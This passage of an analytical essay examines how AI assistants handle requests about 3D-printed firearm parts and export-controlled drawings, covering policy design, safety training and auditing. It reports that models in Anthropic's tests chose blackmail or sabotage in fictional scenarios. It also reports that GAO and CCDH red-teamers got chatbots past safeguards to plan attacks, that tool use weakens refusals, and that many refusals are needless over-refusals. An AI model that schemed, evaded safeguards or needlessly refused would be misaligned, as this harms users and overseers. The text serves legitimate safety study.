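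The Model Spec is more helpful than the usage policies because it concerns what the assistant writes. The October 2025 version calls for "neutral, factual information" without detailed steps or calculations when a subject has both legitimate and harmful uses. It also lets an assistant translate, reformat or otherwise transform material the user supplies, even if the assistant would not be allowed to write that material itself. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the content gains little from a new format. But the assistant may not add missing pieces or correct dangerous details.

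This rule treats similar 3D-printing jobs differently. Converting a mesh from one file format to another resembles reformatting. Recovering an editable CAD model from the mesh requires inferring information the file no longer contains, so the rule seems to forbid it for a gun part. Diagnosing a failed print is a correction, even if the advice is only about the printer. The reasoning doesn't apply as well to export controls. OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that users have the right to share what they upload, but an export-control marking on a drawing is direct evidence that they may not have that right. Under export law, the assistant's reply could also be a violation even if the user learns nothing new from it.

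Of the three sets of rules, Google's follow the law most closely. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*, last changed on 17 December 2024, mentions neither weapons nor export controls. It bans helping people break the law, for example with instructions for making or getting "illegal or regulated substances, goods, or services". Guns are regulated almost everywhere, but the policy doesn't explain whether the ban applies when the user may lawfully have the regulated item. Google may make exceptions for education, art and science, or where the public benefit is large. Google's undated *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* add that Gemini should not produce "guides for building weapons" and that context matters, but they don't define a weapon.

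The model-sharing site Thingiverse has a clearer rule than any of the AI companies because it lists both the gun parts it bans and the props and toys it allows. AI companies could publish similar lists, and one sentence allowing film props would spare many users a pointless argument.

### Nine requests

The table applies the four policies to nine requests from an adult who says they are in the United States and whose account the company has not checked. The first policy appears in its strict form, before anyone narrows the category. Under the third policy, the assistant may use public material even when the part is illegal.

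| Request | Refuse the category | Follow local law | Lawful or public | Graded response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question of gun law | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| A solid film prop | Refuse | Help | Help | Help, and keep it solid |
| A sight mount | Refuse | Help | Help | Help |
| A pistol frame where home manufacture is lawful | Refuse | Help | Help | Explain the law; no build file |
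| A conversion device | Refuse | Refuse | Repeat public material only | Refuse |
| An unlabelled part resembling a controlled one | Refuse | Depends on what the part is | Help | Ask what it fits, then decide |
| A civil aircraft bracket | Refuse | Help | Help | Help |
| A student rocket-engine part | Refuse | Depends on export status | Help with textbook material | Teach the principles; refer the detailed design |
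| A drawing marked as export-controlled | Refuse | Stop unless authorised | Stop unless public or authorised | Stop and refer to the firm's export staff |

Only the blanket refusal policy differs from the others on the first three requests and the aircraft bracket, which suggests that it is wrong about them. Nearly everyone would pause over the marked drawing, though a firm that marks documents too freely will find the delay annoying. Under the permissive policy, an assistant might explain a file for the conversion device, a part that its user could go to prison for making. The policies also differ on the remaining three requests, and those differences are harder to resolve.

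### The pistol frame

An adult who may lawfully own guns and wants to print a pistol frame at home has done nothing wrong. Under two policies, the assistant would give that person a build file, and under two it would not. The case for withholding the file is that federal law treats the frame as the gun, a build file is the most direct help an assistant can give, and the same request could come from a teenager or someone with a violent felony conviction.

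Refusals burden people who had no part in the harm. A gun owner gets less help than someone who restores motorcycles, a hobby that also kills people, because of what strangers might do with the same answer. Gun owners may also notice that AI companies are mostly in places where few people share their interest, and suspect that dislike of guns is part of the reason. A company can't disprove that suspicion, but to avoid reinforcing it, the company should help gun owners freely with mounts, cases, storage and the law, and refuse to help with a frame without hinting that wanting one is shameful.

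AI companies could help with more requests if they verified users. A company could accept customers who had passed a background check, much as Anthropic checks cybersecurity researchers before it loosens its safeguards for them. Privacy is the obstacle. In 1986 Congress barred ATF from setting up a federal gun registry, and many gun owners would be at least as unhappy about a private company keeping a list of their names and the guns they had designed. Some would prefer a refusal, but an optional programme would leave them no worse off than they are now and give the others a choice.

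Until something like that exists, withholding the build file is defensible but not obviously right. That judgment would change if a careful trial showed that an assistant adds almost nothing to what people can already do with a printer and a published file.

### The unlabelled part

A user uploads a mesh with no description and asks the assistant to make it stronger. The part looks a little like a small gun component, and also like a catch for a cupboard door. The assistant can't use the law to decide whether to help, because how the law applies depends on what the part is. Liu and colleagues' results on harmless look-alikes suggest that refusing based on resemblance would often mean refusing harmless requests.

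The natural response is to ask what the part fits against, as a good mechanical engineer would. If the user describes a cupboard and the measurements make sense, the assistant can help. If the user won't say, or gives an answer that doesn't match the part's shape, the assistant can decline to change the part but still explain in general terms why printed catches break. A skilled liar could still get help, but the assistant loses little by asking and avoids refusing everyone who has a broken cupboard.

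Wording matters more here than in most refusals. An assistant that says "This appears to be an illegal weapon component" may be making a false accusation, and the user may reasonably wonder who else has seen it. The assistant can instead say "I can't tell what this part is for", which is true and insults nobody. Under Anthropic's policy, running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has enforced a policy wrongly.

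A company's handling of a flagged request can do more damage than the assistant's reply. Google says on the help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it looks for misuse with automated systems and human review. Human review protects users from a machine's mistakes, but it also lets a stranger read what they wrote, which for an inventor may include an unpatented design. When harmful requests are rare, most flags are wrong, so a company that suspended accounts or called the police over unreviewed flags would mostly be accusing innocent people. Doing nothing can be worse, as the Tumbler Ridge shooting showed, but the user in that case had described scenarios of gun violence, which are much better grounds for a report than the shape of a part. A company could reasonably let a flag based on shape alone affect one answer and nothing else.

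### The student's rocket engine

Many university teams build rockets, and some also build the engines. Suppose a student asks an assistant to design an engine part. US export rules control some rocket-engine technology, partly because the same engineering can be used in missiles, and the student may not know whether the rules cover this engine. Refusing all such requests would turn away students across a whole field of engineering, but full help might give controlled technical data to a foreign person.

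If the assistant tried to apply the law exactly, its answer would depend on the person's nationality and location. Just Security gives an example in which the same information may need no licence when it goes to a Canadian in Canada, may count as a deemed export when it goes to a South African in the United States, and may be forbidden altogether when it goes to a Russian in Russia. A student team could easily include people from several countries. The assistant would then give one member the drawing and refuse another, even though they work together and will talk to each other anyway.

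Companies have made this problem worse by being too cautious. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export-compliance checks had discriminated against some non-citizens it was hiring. Export law requires firms to treat some people differently, but an overcautious compliance department can easily extend that treatment to people the law protects, such as permanent residents and refugees. An assistant that became evasive whenever a user mentioned India or Iran would discriminate in the same way on a much larger scale, and few of those users could prove it had.

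It is fairer and more practical to base the answer on the part requested. The assistant would fully explain the principles taught in engineering courses to everyone on the team, help them check their own calculations against those principles, and advise them on testing safely. It would not give anyone a finished design for the parts that give a controlled engine its performance. For those, it would send the team to the university's export-control office, which can find out who is on the team and what the engine is for.

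This restriction denies the American students a drawing that the law would have let them have. For a small teaching engine it may also be pointless, since governments that want missiles have better sources than undergraduates. A company could therefore be less restrictive about modest student engines once the State Department or the Commerce Department confirmed that it may. Until then, students will have to wait to hear from the export office.

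## Training an assistant to follow the policy

A developer can put its rules for requests about pistol frames or marked drawings in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that safety instructions in the system prompt on Claude.ai improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests. But businesses that build their own products on a model usually write their own system prompts, so developers also train the rules into the model itself.

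Developers write a rule, have specialists label example requests, and train the model on those examples. They then test the model on requests it has not seen and fix whatever went wrong.

### Rules and labels

The rule has to include its exceptions, or the model will learn to avoid the topic. A rule such as "Do not design gun parts" would teach it to refuse film props. A better rule would list what it forbids, such as conversion devices, and what it allows, such as solid props.

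Ordinary annotators could not apply such a rule reliably. A firearms lawyer knows which half of an AR-15 is the receiver, and an export specialist knows to ask what alloy a bracket is made of and whether anyone has produced it for a civil aircraft. A label of "help" or "refuse" leaves out most of what the specialist knows, so it is more useful to record the right response, the fact that decided it and what would have changed the answer. If two specialists disagree, the rule is probably unclear, and the developer should rewrite it before training on either answer.

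### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two requests that differ in one fact, and that fact changes the right answer. Suppose one user wants a solid prop pistol for a film, and another wants the same prop with an interior that could hold working parts. Both requests mention a pistol and a film, so the model can't use those words to decide which one to refuse.

*Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on political persuasion. The goal was for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer other political questions. Training it mainly on examples of refusal raised its refusal rate on manipulative requests from 9.47% to 84.75%. The model also refused 74% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 2% before the training.

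Adding matched pairs to the training data greatly reduced this kind of error. On 1,539 pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues had kept out of training, wrongful refusals of the harmless request fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, but correct refusals of the harmful one also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. Per hundred pairs, that is about 29 fewer needless refusals and four more harmful answers. This tradeoff looks good for sight mounts and bad for conversion devices, so a developer might use different mixtures of data for the two. The results come from one small model and one topic, and the datasets compared were not perfectly matched.

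They also found that an automated pipeline can lose its hardest examples. They prompted the model to write its own refusals for training, and discarded any request for which it failed to produce one. They discarded 19.88% of requests when the model had a single attempt at each, but only 0.20% when they used repeated attempts with stronger prompting.

The harmless examples have to resemble the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a method that takes harmful training requests, extracts the phrases that set off refusals, and builds harmless requests around those phrases. Training with these requests balanced safety and usefulness much better than training with a general collection of harmless instructions, even with far fewer examples.

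Pairs are harder to build when the request includes a file. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) presents image-and-text pairs in which a small change reverses the right answer. For example, replacing "behind" with "beyond" changes whether a question about where to stand near a protective railing is safe. For 60 pairs, the researchers edited the image instead, but only 14 of those pairs were identical outside the intended area. Drawings could have the same problem. If all the export-controlled examples were scans and all the others were clean CAD exports, a model might learn to refuse scans.

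### What each method rewards

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on requests paired with approved answers to make those answers more likely. The model has to infer the rule from the examples, which is difficult when the rule depends on a detail as specific as whether a blank comes with a jig.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a policy directly. OpenAI first trained a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then added the relevant policy text to each prompt, had the model reason about the policy before answering, and trained it on the reasoning and answers with the policy text removed from the prompts. The model therefore had to learn the policy well enough to recall it. In a second stage, which used reinforcement learning, a separate reward model with access to the policy scored the model's answers.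 Unlike imitation, this rewards compliance with the policy rather than similarity to an approved answer. OpenAI reports that o1, which it trained this way, was better than GPT-4o both at refusing malicious requests and at answering harmless ones. The two models differ in many other respects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

In 2025 OpenAI changed what the second stage rewards. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that refusal training made models depend too much on how malicious a request sounded. An earlier model, o3, fully answered one version of a technical question about fireworks and refused another that sought the same information. The new reward is

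r = h × s

where s measures how well the answer complies with the safety policy and h measures how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. A good explanation of why the assistant can't do something, with a useful alternative, can also earn a high h. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match. The policy now turns on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, and troubleshooting counts, so advice on a failed print could break it even if the assistant designed nothing.

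Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one using refusal training and the other safe-completion training, and tested them on about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. Its safe answers to malicious prompts were also more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found it more helpful on 53% of prompts and less helpful on 30%. Less encouragingly for gun parts, it was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor.

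Anthropic trains its models from a long document about the values and behaviour it wants, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes itself as crucial to training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using such principles. Its tests put a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal through blackmail or sabotage. Before extra training, the model did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of a model declining to misbehave reduced this only to 15%. When the answers in the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

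These tests concern a model's own misconduct, not users' requests for parts. They are still a reason to have export specialists write down why a drawing needs a referral, and to train the assistant on both the explanation and the referral.

### Scoring one pair

OpenAI's formula penalises both dangerous answers and useless ones, but the size of each penalty is easier to see in an additive rule:

score = h − a × d − b × n

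Here h is again helpfulness, d is the amount of hazardous detail, and n is the amount of permitted help the answer leaves out. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The developer chooses the penalties a and b.

Suppose an engineer uploads a drawing of a bracket and asks for a lighter version. In the other half of the pair, the only difference is an export-control marking on the drawing. The policy permits a finished redesign of the unmarked bracket. For the marked one, it permits only general advice on making brackets lighter and a referral to the firm's export staff. If the redesign has a helpfulness of 1 and the advice 0.4, then setting a = 2 and b = 1 gives these scores:

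| Answer | Unmarked drawing | Marked drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Finished redesign | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| General advice and referral | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Flat refusal | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 |

The right answer scores highest in both columns. A flat refusal scores lower even for the marked drawing, because it withholds advice that anyone is allowed to have. If the developer cut *a* to 0.5, redesigning the part in the marked drawing would score 0.5, which is more than the advice would score, and training would teach the model to ignore the marking.

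The choice of penalties also matters when the model can't tell which half of the pair it has. The scan might have cut off the corner where a marking would be. Let p be the share of such scans that come from marked drawings. The redesign then scores 1 − ap on average, and the advice scores 0.4 − 0.6b(1 − p). The redesign wins when

p < 0.6(1 + b) ÷ (a + 0.6b)

| Penalty for hazardous detail (a) | Penalty for needless withholding (b) | Redesign wins if p is below |
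|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 46% |
| 10 | 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 5 | 28% |

Raising a makes the assistant more cautious, and raising b makes it more willing to help. With the same numbers, OpenAI's formula would put the boundary at 60%. It also gives zero to both a fully dangerous answer and a harmless but useless one, so a developer who considers the dangerous answer much worse would need a separate penalty.

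During training, p depends on the examples the developer chose, not on what real users send. In a set of matched pairs, half the requests are harmful by design. With a = 10 and b = 1, a model trained on cropped scans, half of them from marked drawings, would learn to withhold the redesign. If only 1% of real users' cropped scans came from marked drawings, that model would be far too cautious. Developers can correct for this by mixing in ordinary requests in roughly realistic proportions.

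### Separate classifiers

A developer can also train a separate classifier to check requests and answers. The classifier is trained to label them correctly, so it can block an answer but can't write a better one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that systems like theirs, which write CAD programs, could help people design regulated objects, and recommend human review and safety checks specific to the field.

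*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier that checks requests before the assistant answers. Its developers wrote detailed policies, divided them into 2,940 subcategories and used a language model to generate examples, pairing each harmful subcategory with a similar harmless one. Harmless requests close to a policy boundary make up 47.9% of the roughly 1.26 million examples. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller version of the classifier missed 9.5% of harmful requests on average and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. One of its 29 policies on harmful content covers weapons and firearms, but none covers export controls, so a company would have to write that policy itself.

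Anthropic developed the approach that HaloGuard follows. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version, with separate classifiers for requests and answers, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of Claude.ai conversations and required 23.7% more computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request. This should suit CAD work, because the purpose of a program for an unlabelled shape may be clear only when it is read with the user's request.

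Reading everything together takes more computing power, so Cunningham and colleagues added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple detector that uses the model's internal calculations. The system used about a fortieth as much computing power as the single classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Anthropic built it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not guns or aircraft parts.

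A classifier that affects few requests overall can still heavily burden a few users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, covers outside companies' tests of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of its tasks, most of them science questions, went to an older model. Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. A classifier for gun and aerospace parts could likewise have little effect on most users but obstruct nearly every gunsmith and aircraft engineer, so developers should measure its errors separately for those groups.

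### From chat to CAD agents

Much safety training uses conversations in which a user asks and the model replies. A CAD agent may instead work through many steps before it produces a file. *RocketSmith* (2026) describes an earlier system, CADSmith, that writes a CAD program and corrects it over repeated rounds. By the time such an agent exports a file, pages of code and measurements may have followed the user's request.

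Anthropic had a related problem with Claude 4. According to Kutasov and colleagues, nearly all its training on harmful requests used chats without tools, which had been enough for earlier models but did not prepare Claude 4 for situations where it could act. The researchers later added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of these chats. Although the tools were useless for the requests, the change produced a small but significant improvement in the tests of blackmail and sabotage.

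The best evidence on refusals comes from *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, October 2026), a study of 11 multimodal models, which can read images as well as text. The researchers gave each model harmful requests with images from three benchmarks, MM-SafetyBench, VLSBench and HoliSafe. Each model answered with and without four tools, which could zoom in on an image, tag its contents, read its text and run code on it.

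With tools, all 11 models had a higher rate of failing to refuse on all three benchmarks. The average failure rate rose by 5.7 percentage points, a relative increase of 17.7%. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 14.6% to 16.8%, and for Claude Opus 4.7 from 20.8% to 25.5%. The largest relative increase was 68.7%, for GLM-5V-Turbo on HoliSafe, where the rate rose from 24.9% to 42.0%. In a separate test of Google's own image-tool system for Gemini 3 Flash, the average failure rate rose from 33.1% to 48.2%, so the effect doesn't depend on the researchers' software.

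Takehi and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that the original request gets lost among the tools' output. Failures became more common as the number of tool calls grew, but the same pattern would appear because a model that recognises a harmful request immediately has little reason to call a tool. The second is that models become preoccupied with describing what the tools found. Even among refusals, 52.3% of answers with tools began by summarising the image. Using tools at all seems to matter more than what they return, since a fake zoom tool that returned the original image led to almost the same failure rate as a real one.

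As a remedy, the researchers repeated the original request and image just before the final answer. This reduced failures in every model, by 7.6% on average, but did not eliminate them. Before exporting a file, a CAD agent could similarly reread the request, any marking on the drawing and what the user said the part was for. This would take little extra computation, but nobody appears to have tested it on CAD work.

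The models Takehi and colleagues studied are no longer the newest, and none of them designed a part. The researchers also didn't measure whether tools changed how many harmless requests the models refused. This matters because a model that gets better at refusing malicious requests can also refuse more legitimate ones. Anthropic's June 2026 results for Claude Sonnet 5 showed both changes in cybersecurity tests with its coding agent, where the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) found in other tests of cybersecurity agents that refusals depended more on the wording of a request than on the setting the agent was working in.

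A company that sells a CAD agent should include complete design sessions in its training. In one of two matched sessions, the agent might find an export marking only when it opens the third file. The model would then learn to change course after it has started work, which it can't learn from a single chat exchange.

### When the training data is itself controlled

The most realistic training examples may be illegal to share. Sending a controlled drawing to a foreign labeller may break export rules, and sending real gun files to an unlicensed contractor in New Jersey could be a crime there. Even a collection of such files held legally would be dangerous if it leaked.

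One solution is to share abstract descriptions of what makes a request dangerous, without sharing the dangerous material itself. Anthropic did this for nuclear weapons with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US warheads. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the agency developed a list of warning signs during a year of testing. Anthropic says the NNSA wrote the list so that it could be shared with the company, which used it to build a classifier. Anthropic then generated hundreds of artificial prompts, the agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and they repeated the process to improve the classifier.

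In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that only about a quarter of the prompts were harmless, too few to rule out a false-positive rate of 1% or more. In real use, the classifier did flag harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviewed flagged conversations in groups, correctly classified these as harmless. Combining defences also helped in Liu and colleagues' tests on 3D shapes.

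The State Department or the Commerce Department could produce a similar list for aerospace parts. An entry might describe a user who asks for the finished design of a military component and whose drawing carries a marking, without including any real drawing. ATF could do the same for gun parts, and much of its list would come directly from published law.

Developers can also have authorised specialists label real drawings on a secure system. That protects the drawings during labelling, but an assistant trained on them might later reproduce them for anyone who asked. Using them to train a classifier is safer, because a classifier returns only a label. Anthropic's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) studies a way to keep dual-use knowledge in separate parts of a model that the developer can switch on or off. If the method proves reliable, a company could turn on aerospace knowledge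 only for customers it had checked.

Harmless stand-ins are probably enough for most training. A developer can invent an aircraft, draw an ordinary bracket for it and add a fictional export marking. A cupboard latch can stand in for a gun mechanism when teaching the assistant to ask what an unlabelled part fits. Kutasov and colleagues' results give some reason to expect such lessons to carry over. They trained a model on conversations in which a user, not the model, faced an ethical dilemma, and the model's own behaviour in the blackmail and sabotage tests improved greatly.

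Stand-ins can still be too neat, with large, legible markings where a real drawing may have a faded stamp on the second page. Specialists who are allowed to see real drawings could test the finished model on their own secure system and send the developer only a description of each mistake. The developer could then invent new stand-ins with the same fault as the real drawing, such as a faint stamp or a missing page.

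## Auditing how a policy works in practice

An assistant can do well on its developer's examples and still fail when the export-control stamp on a drawing is faint or the user writes in Portuguese. An audit looks for such failures by checking the assistant's behaviour against a stated rule. For example, if the rule is to explain the law on home-made pistol frames but never supply a build file, the auditor asks about frames in many ways and counts how often the assistant follows both parts.

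A capability test measures whether the model could design a working frame, regardless of what its rules allow. Red-teaming looks for any way past the safeguards, and a single success is enough to show that one exists.

In April 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for weaknesses. It randomly assigned each platform a bombing or a power grid attack and ran each one once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that every platform's safeguards reacted, for instance by refusing or suspending the account, and that investigators got past them with common techniques. Each platform produced a feasible plan in under 12 hours. This is a serious finding about what a persistent person could obtain, but one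 run per platform can't show how often the assistants fail with ordinary users.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" more broadly. It calls for outside experts to verify a company's safety claims and inspect its practices, with secure access to non-public information. This broader kind of audit is worth having because someone who only chats with an assistant can't learn whether the company reviews a flag before it suspends an account. The paper describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels.

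### Designing the tests

The auditor should first choose one version of the policy and one version of the assistant to test. Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced new usage policies in November 2026, so an audit that ran all month would have judged early and late answers by different rules. Some rules are also too vague to audit. For example, Anthropic doesn't say whether a single part is a weapon, so a tester can't mark an answer about a gun magazine right or wrong. The auditor can ask the company for a ruling or report the gap as a finding.

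Specialists then write down the correct response to each test request before anyone runs it. The requests should cover every class that the policy treats differently, such as props, sight mounts, frames, conversion devices and marked drawings. Each forbidden request needs a harmless control, as in the matched pairs used for training, because otherwise an assistant that refused everything would get a perfect score.

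The same request should also be tested in several languages and with several stated locations. The answers should match across locations unless the policy follows local law, in which case the correct answer may differ between Texas and New Jersey. Tests should include both single questions and long conversations, because a user may start by asking why brackets crack and share a drawing marked as export-controlled twenty messages later. Assistants can also lengthen conversations by inviting follow-ups. Kaun (2026), of the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that 99% of GPT-5's answers did this in tests on self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, compared with 9% of GPT-4's.

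Auditors also need to repeat the tests with a CAD agent, since models with tools refuse harmful requests less often. In some of those sessions, an export marking should appear only late in the job.

Nobody can test every combination thoroughly. Nine classes of request, four languages, three locations, two lengths of conversation and two settings make 432 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 129,600 tests. A practical audit uses a random sample across the combinations and adds tests where specialists expect trouble.

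Graders shouldn't know which model wrote each answer, because a grader who admires one company may read its model's answers generously. Two graders should mark each answer independently, and the auditor should report how often they agreed. An AI grader can handle more answers, but the auditor has to check a sample of its marks against the specialists'.

### What to measure

The hazardous-help rate is the share of forbidden requests that receive some of the detail the policy prohibits. The over-refusal rate is the share of permitted requests that the assistant refuses. An auditor should report both rates for each class of request, because an assistant can have a good average and still refuse every gunsmith.

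Graders have to read each whole response to get these rates right. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), which announces a benchmark on terrorist misuse, reports that 57% of responses were full refusals. Another 15% opened with a refusal and then supplied the content. Someone who read only the first sentence of each response would have put the refusal rate at 72%.

A simple failure rate treats a careless hint and a complete build file as equally bad. To correct this, the auditor can give each failure a weight *w* and divide the total by the number of tests, *n*:

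severity-weighted failure = (w₁ + w₂ + … ) ÷ n

Suppose a hint has a weight of 1 and a working build file a weight of 100. In 300 tests each, one assistant gives nine hints and another supplies one build file. The second assistant fails less often, in 0.33% of tests against 3%, but its severity score, the average weight per test, is about 11 times higher, at 0.33 against 0.03. The weights are a matter of judgement, so the auditor should publish them before the tests begin.

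To measure consistency across groups, the auditor sends pairs of requests that are identical except for a name, nationality or language. For example, an auditor might send 400 pairs about student rocket engines, in which one student mentions growing up in Iran and the other in Canada. The assistant might refuse only the first student in 30 pairs and only the second in 10. If it treated the two alike, random variation would produce a split at least that uneven in about one of every 450 audits. The refusal rates would differ by only five percentage points, too little to notice in a handful of conversations.

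Partial answers need separate grades for usefulness and hazard. For a marked drawing, the specialists might list general advice on saving weight, an honest reason for stopping and a referral to the firm's export staff, and give credit for each. A reply that says only "consult a professional" is safe but gets almost no credit for usefulness. The hazard grade matters because a partial answer can still be unsafe. Kaun reports that CCDH found harmful content in 53% of GPT-5's answers and 43% of GPT-4's, although OpenAI had introduced safe completions with GPT-5. These findings show how much depends on who does the grading, but they don't refute OpenAI's more favourable results, because CCDH used its own definition of harm and chose subjects far from engineering.

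### How many tests are enough

An assistant that passes 300 tests out of 300 may still fail about one time in a hundred. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If none of n tests fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

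Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on the type of failure. It would be excellent for needless refusals of sight mounts. But if 5,000 people a year asked for a conversion device (a number invented for illustration), a 1% failure rate would mean the assistant gave out 50 build files. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many tests. The running cost in the table comes from Chen and colleagues' CAD tests, in which GPT-6 Astra cost about $3.18 a part. We assume that one grader spends five minutes on each answer.

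| Upper bound to establish | Tests needed, with no failures | Running cost | Grading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $950 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $9,500 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $95,000 | 2,500 hours |

A large AI company could easily afford the computing, but it would have a harder time finding 2,500 hours of a firearms lawyer's or export specialist's time, especially with two graders for each answer.

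The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent, and often they aren't. If an auditor writes 30 requests and runs each one ten times, the ten answers to a request will tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between those answers is 0.5, the 300 tests carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 5.3%. Dividing the tests among classes also weakens the result. With ten classes of 30 tests each, the upper bound for any one class is 9.5%, even if every test is clean.

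Auditors can save effort by testing where failures are most likely. Suppose specialists expect severe failures only in long CAD sessions where an export-control marking appears late, and these sessions make up 1% of use. If 300 tests of such sessions produced no severe failures, auditors could estimate that the failure rate in them is at most about 1%, or 1 in 10,000 of all use. That estimate assumes the specialists are right that no severe failures occur elsewhere, which auditors can help check with a smaller random sample of ordinary requests.

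### The CCDH study of ten chatbots

The best-known outside test of weapons advice is CCDH's *Killer Apps*, published with CNN in March 2026. In November and December 2025, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and questioned ten popular chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists 18 scenarios, including school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and the bombing of synagogues and political party offices.

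Each scenario had four messages, according to Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*. Two suggested that the user had violence in mind, and two asked for help, typically with a location or a weapon. The researchers ran each combination twice and scored 720 responses, 72 from each chatbot. They recorded whether the chatbot gave actionable help or refused, and separately whether it discouraged the user.

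On average, the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases. Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Perplexity helped in 100% of responses and Meta AI in 97%. ChatGPT helped in 61%, according to *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, a Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner. Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI and Replika also helped more than half the time. Only Snapchat's My AI and Claude refused more than half the time. Claude refused in 49 of its 72 responses (68%) and discouraged the user in 76%, so it sometimes discouraged an attack without refusing the request.

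The differences between the best and worst systems are much too large to be chance, but smaller ones, such as the two-response gap between Perplexity and Meta AI, mean little. If all 72 of Claude's responses had been independent, its true refusal rate could have been anywhere from about 57% to 78%. The real uncertainty is larger because each combination was run twice, so the responses were not all independent.

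In The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026), Google said the researchers tested an older model and that its current one gives nothing actionable "beyond what can be found in a library or on the open web". OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since strengthened its safeguards. Meta and Microsoft announced fixes, and Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers.

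Google's complaint about the old model is fair for readers who want to know which assistant is safe today, and it's a good reason to give any audit an expiry date. Its point about libraries is weaker. A gun shop's address is public, but OpenAI's rules tell its assistant not to help with an announced crime even when the help is trivial. The study tested whether chatbots stop helping a user who seems to be planning an attack, and most kept helping.

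The CCDH study is much less informative about build files. The researchers asked where to buy weapons and which ones to choose, and the chatbots replied in prose, so the scenarios did not test whether an assistant can recognise what a part is for, decide whether a frame is finished or notice an export marking. A chatbot that passed every scenario could still give a CAD file to a polite user who never mentions violence, and one that failed them all might be unable to model a working part. Every scenario also began with warning signs, so a chatbot that refused every question about guns would have passed. CCDH judged the answers by its own standard, that such requests deserve "an immediate and total refusal". An audit of a policy that lets adults ask about rifles would need controls in which a hunter asks the same question without the threats.

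### What the benchmarks cover

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit group in London, published a benchmark that graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to single questions in English. The models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives but only about a third of those concerning edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or getting hold of guns. This difference is a good reason to report each class of weapon separately.

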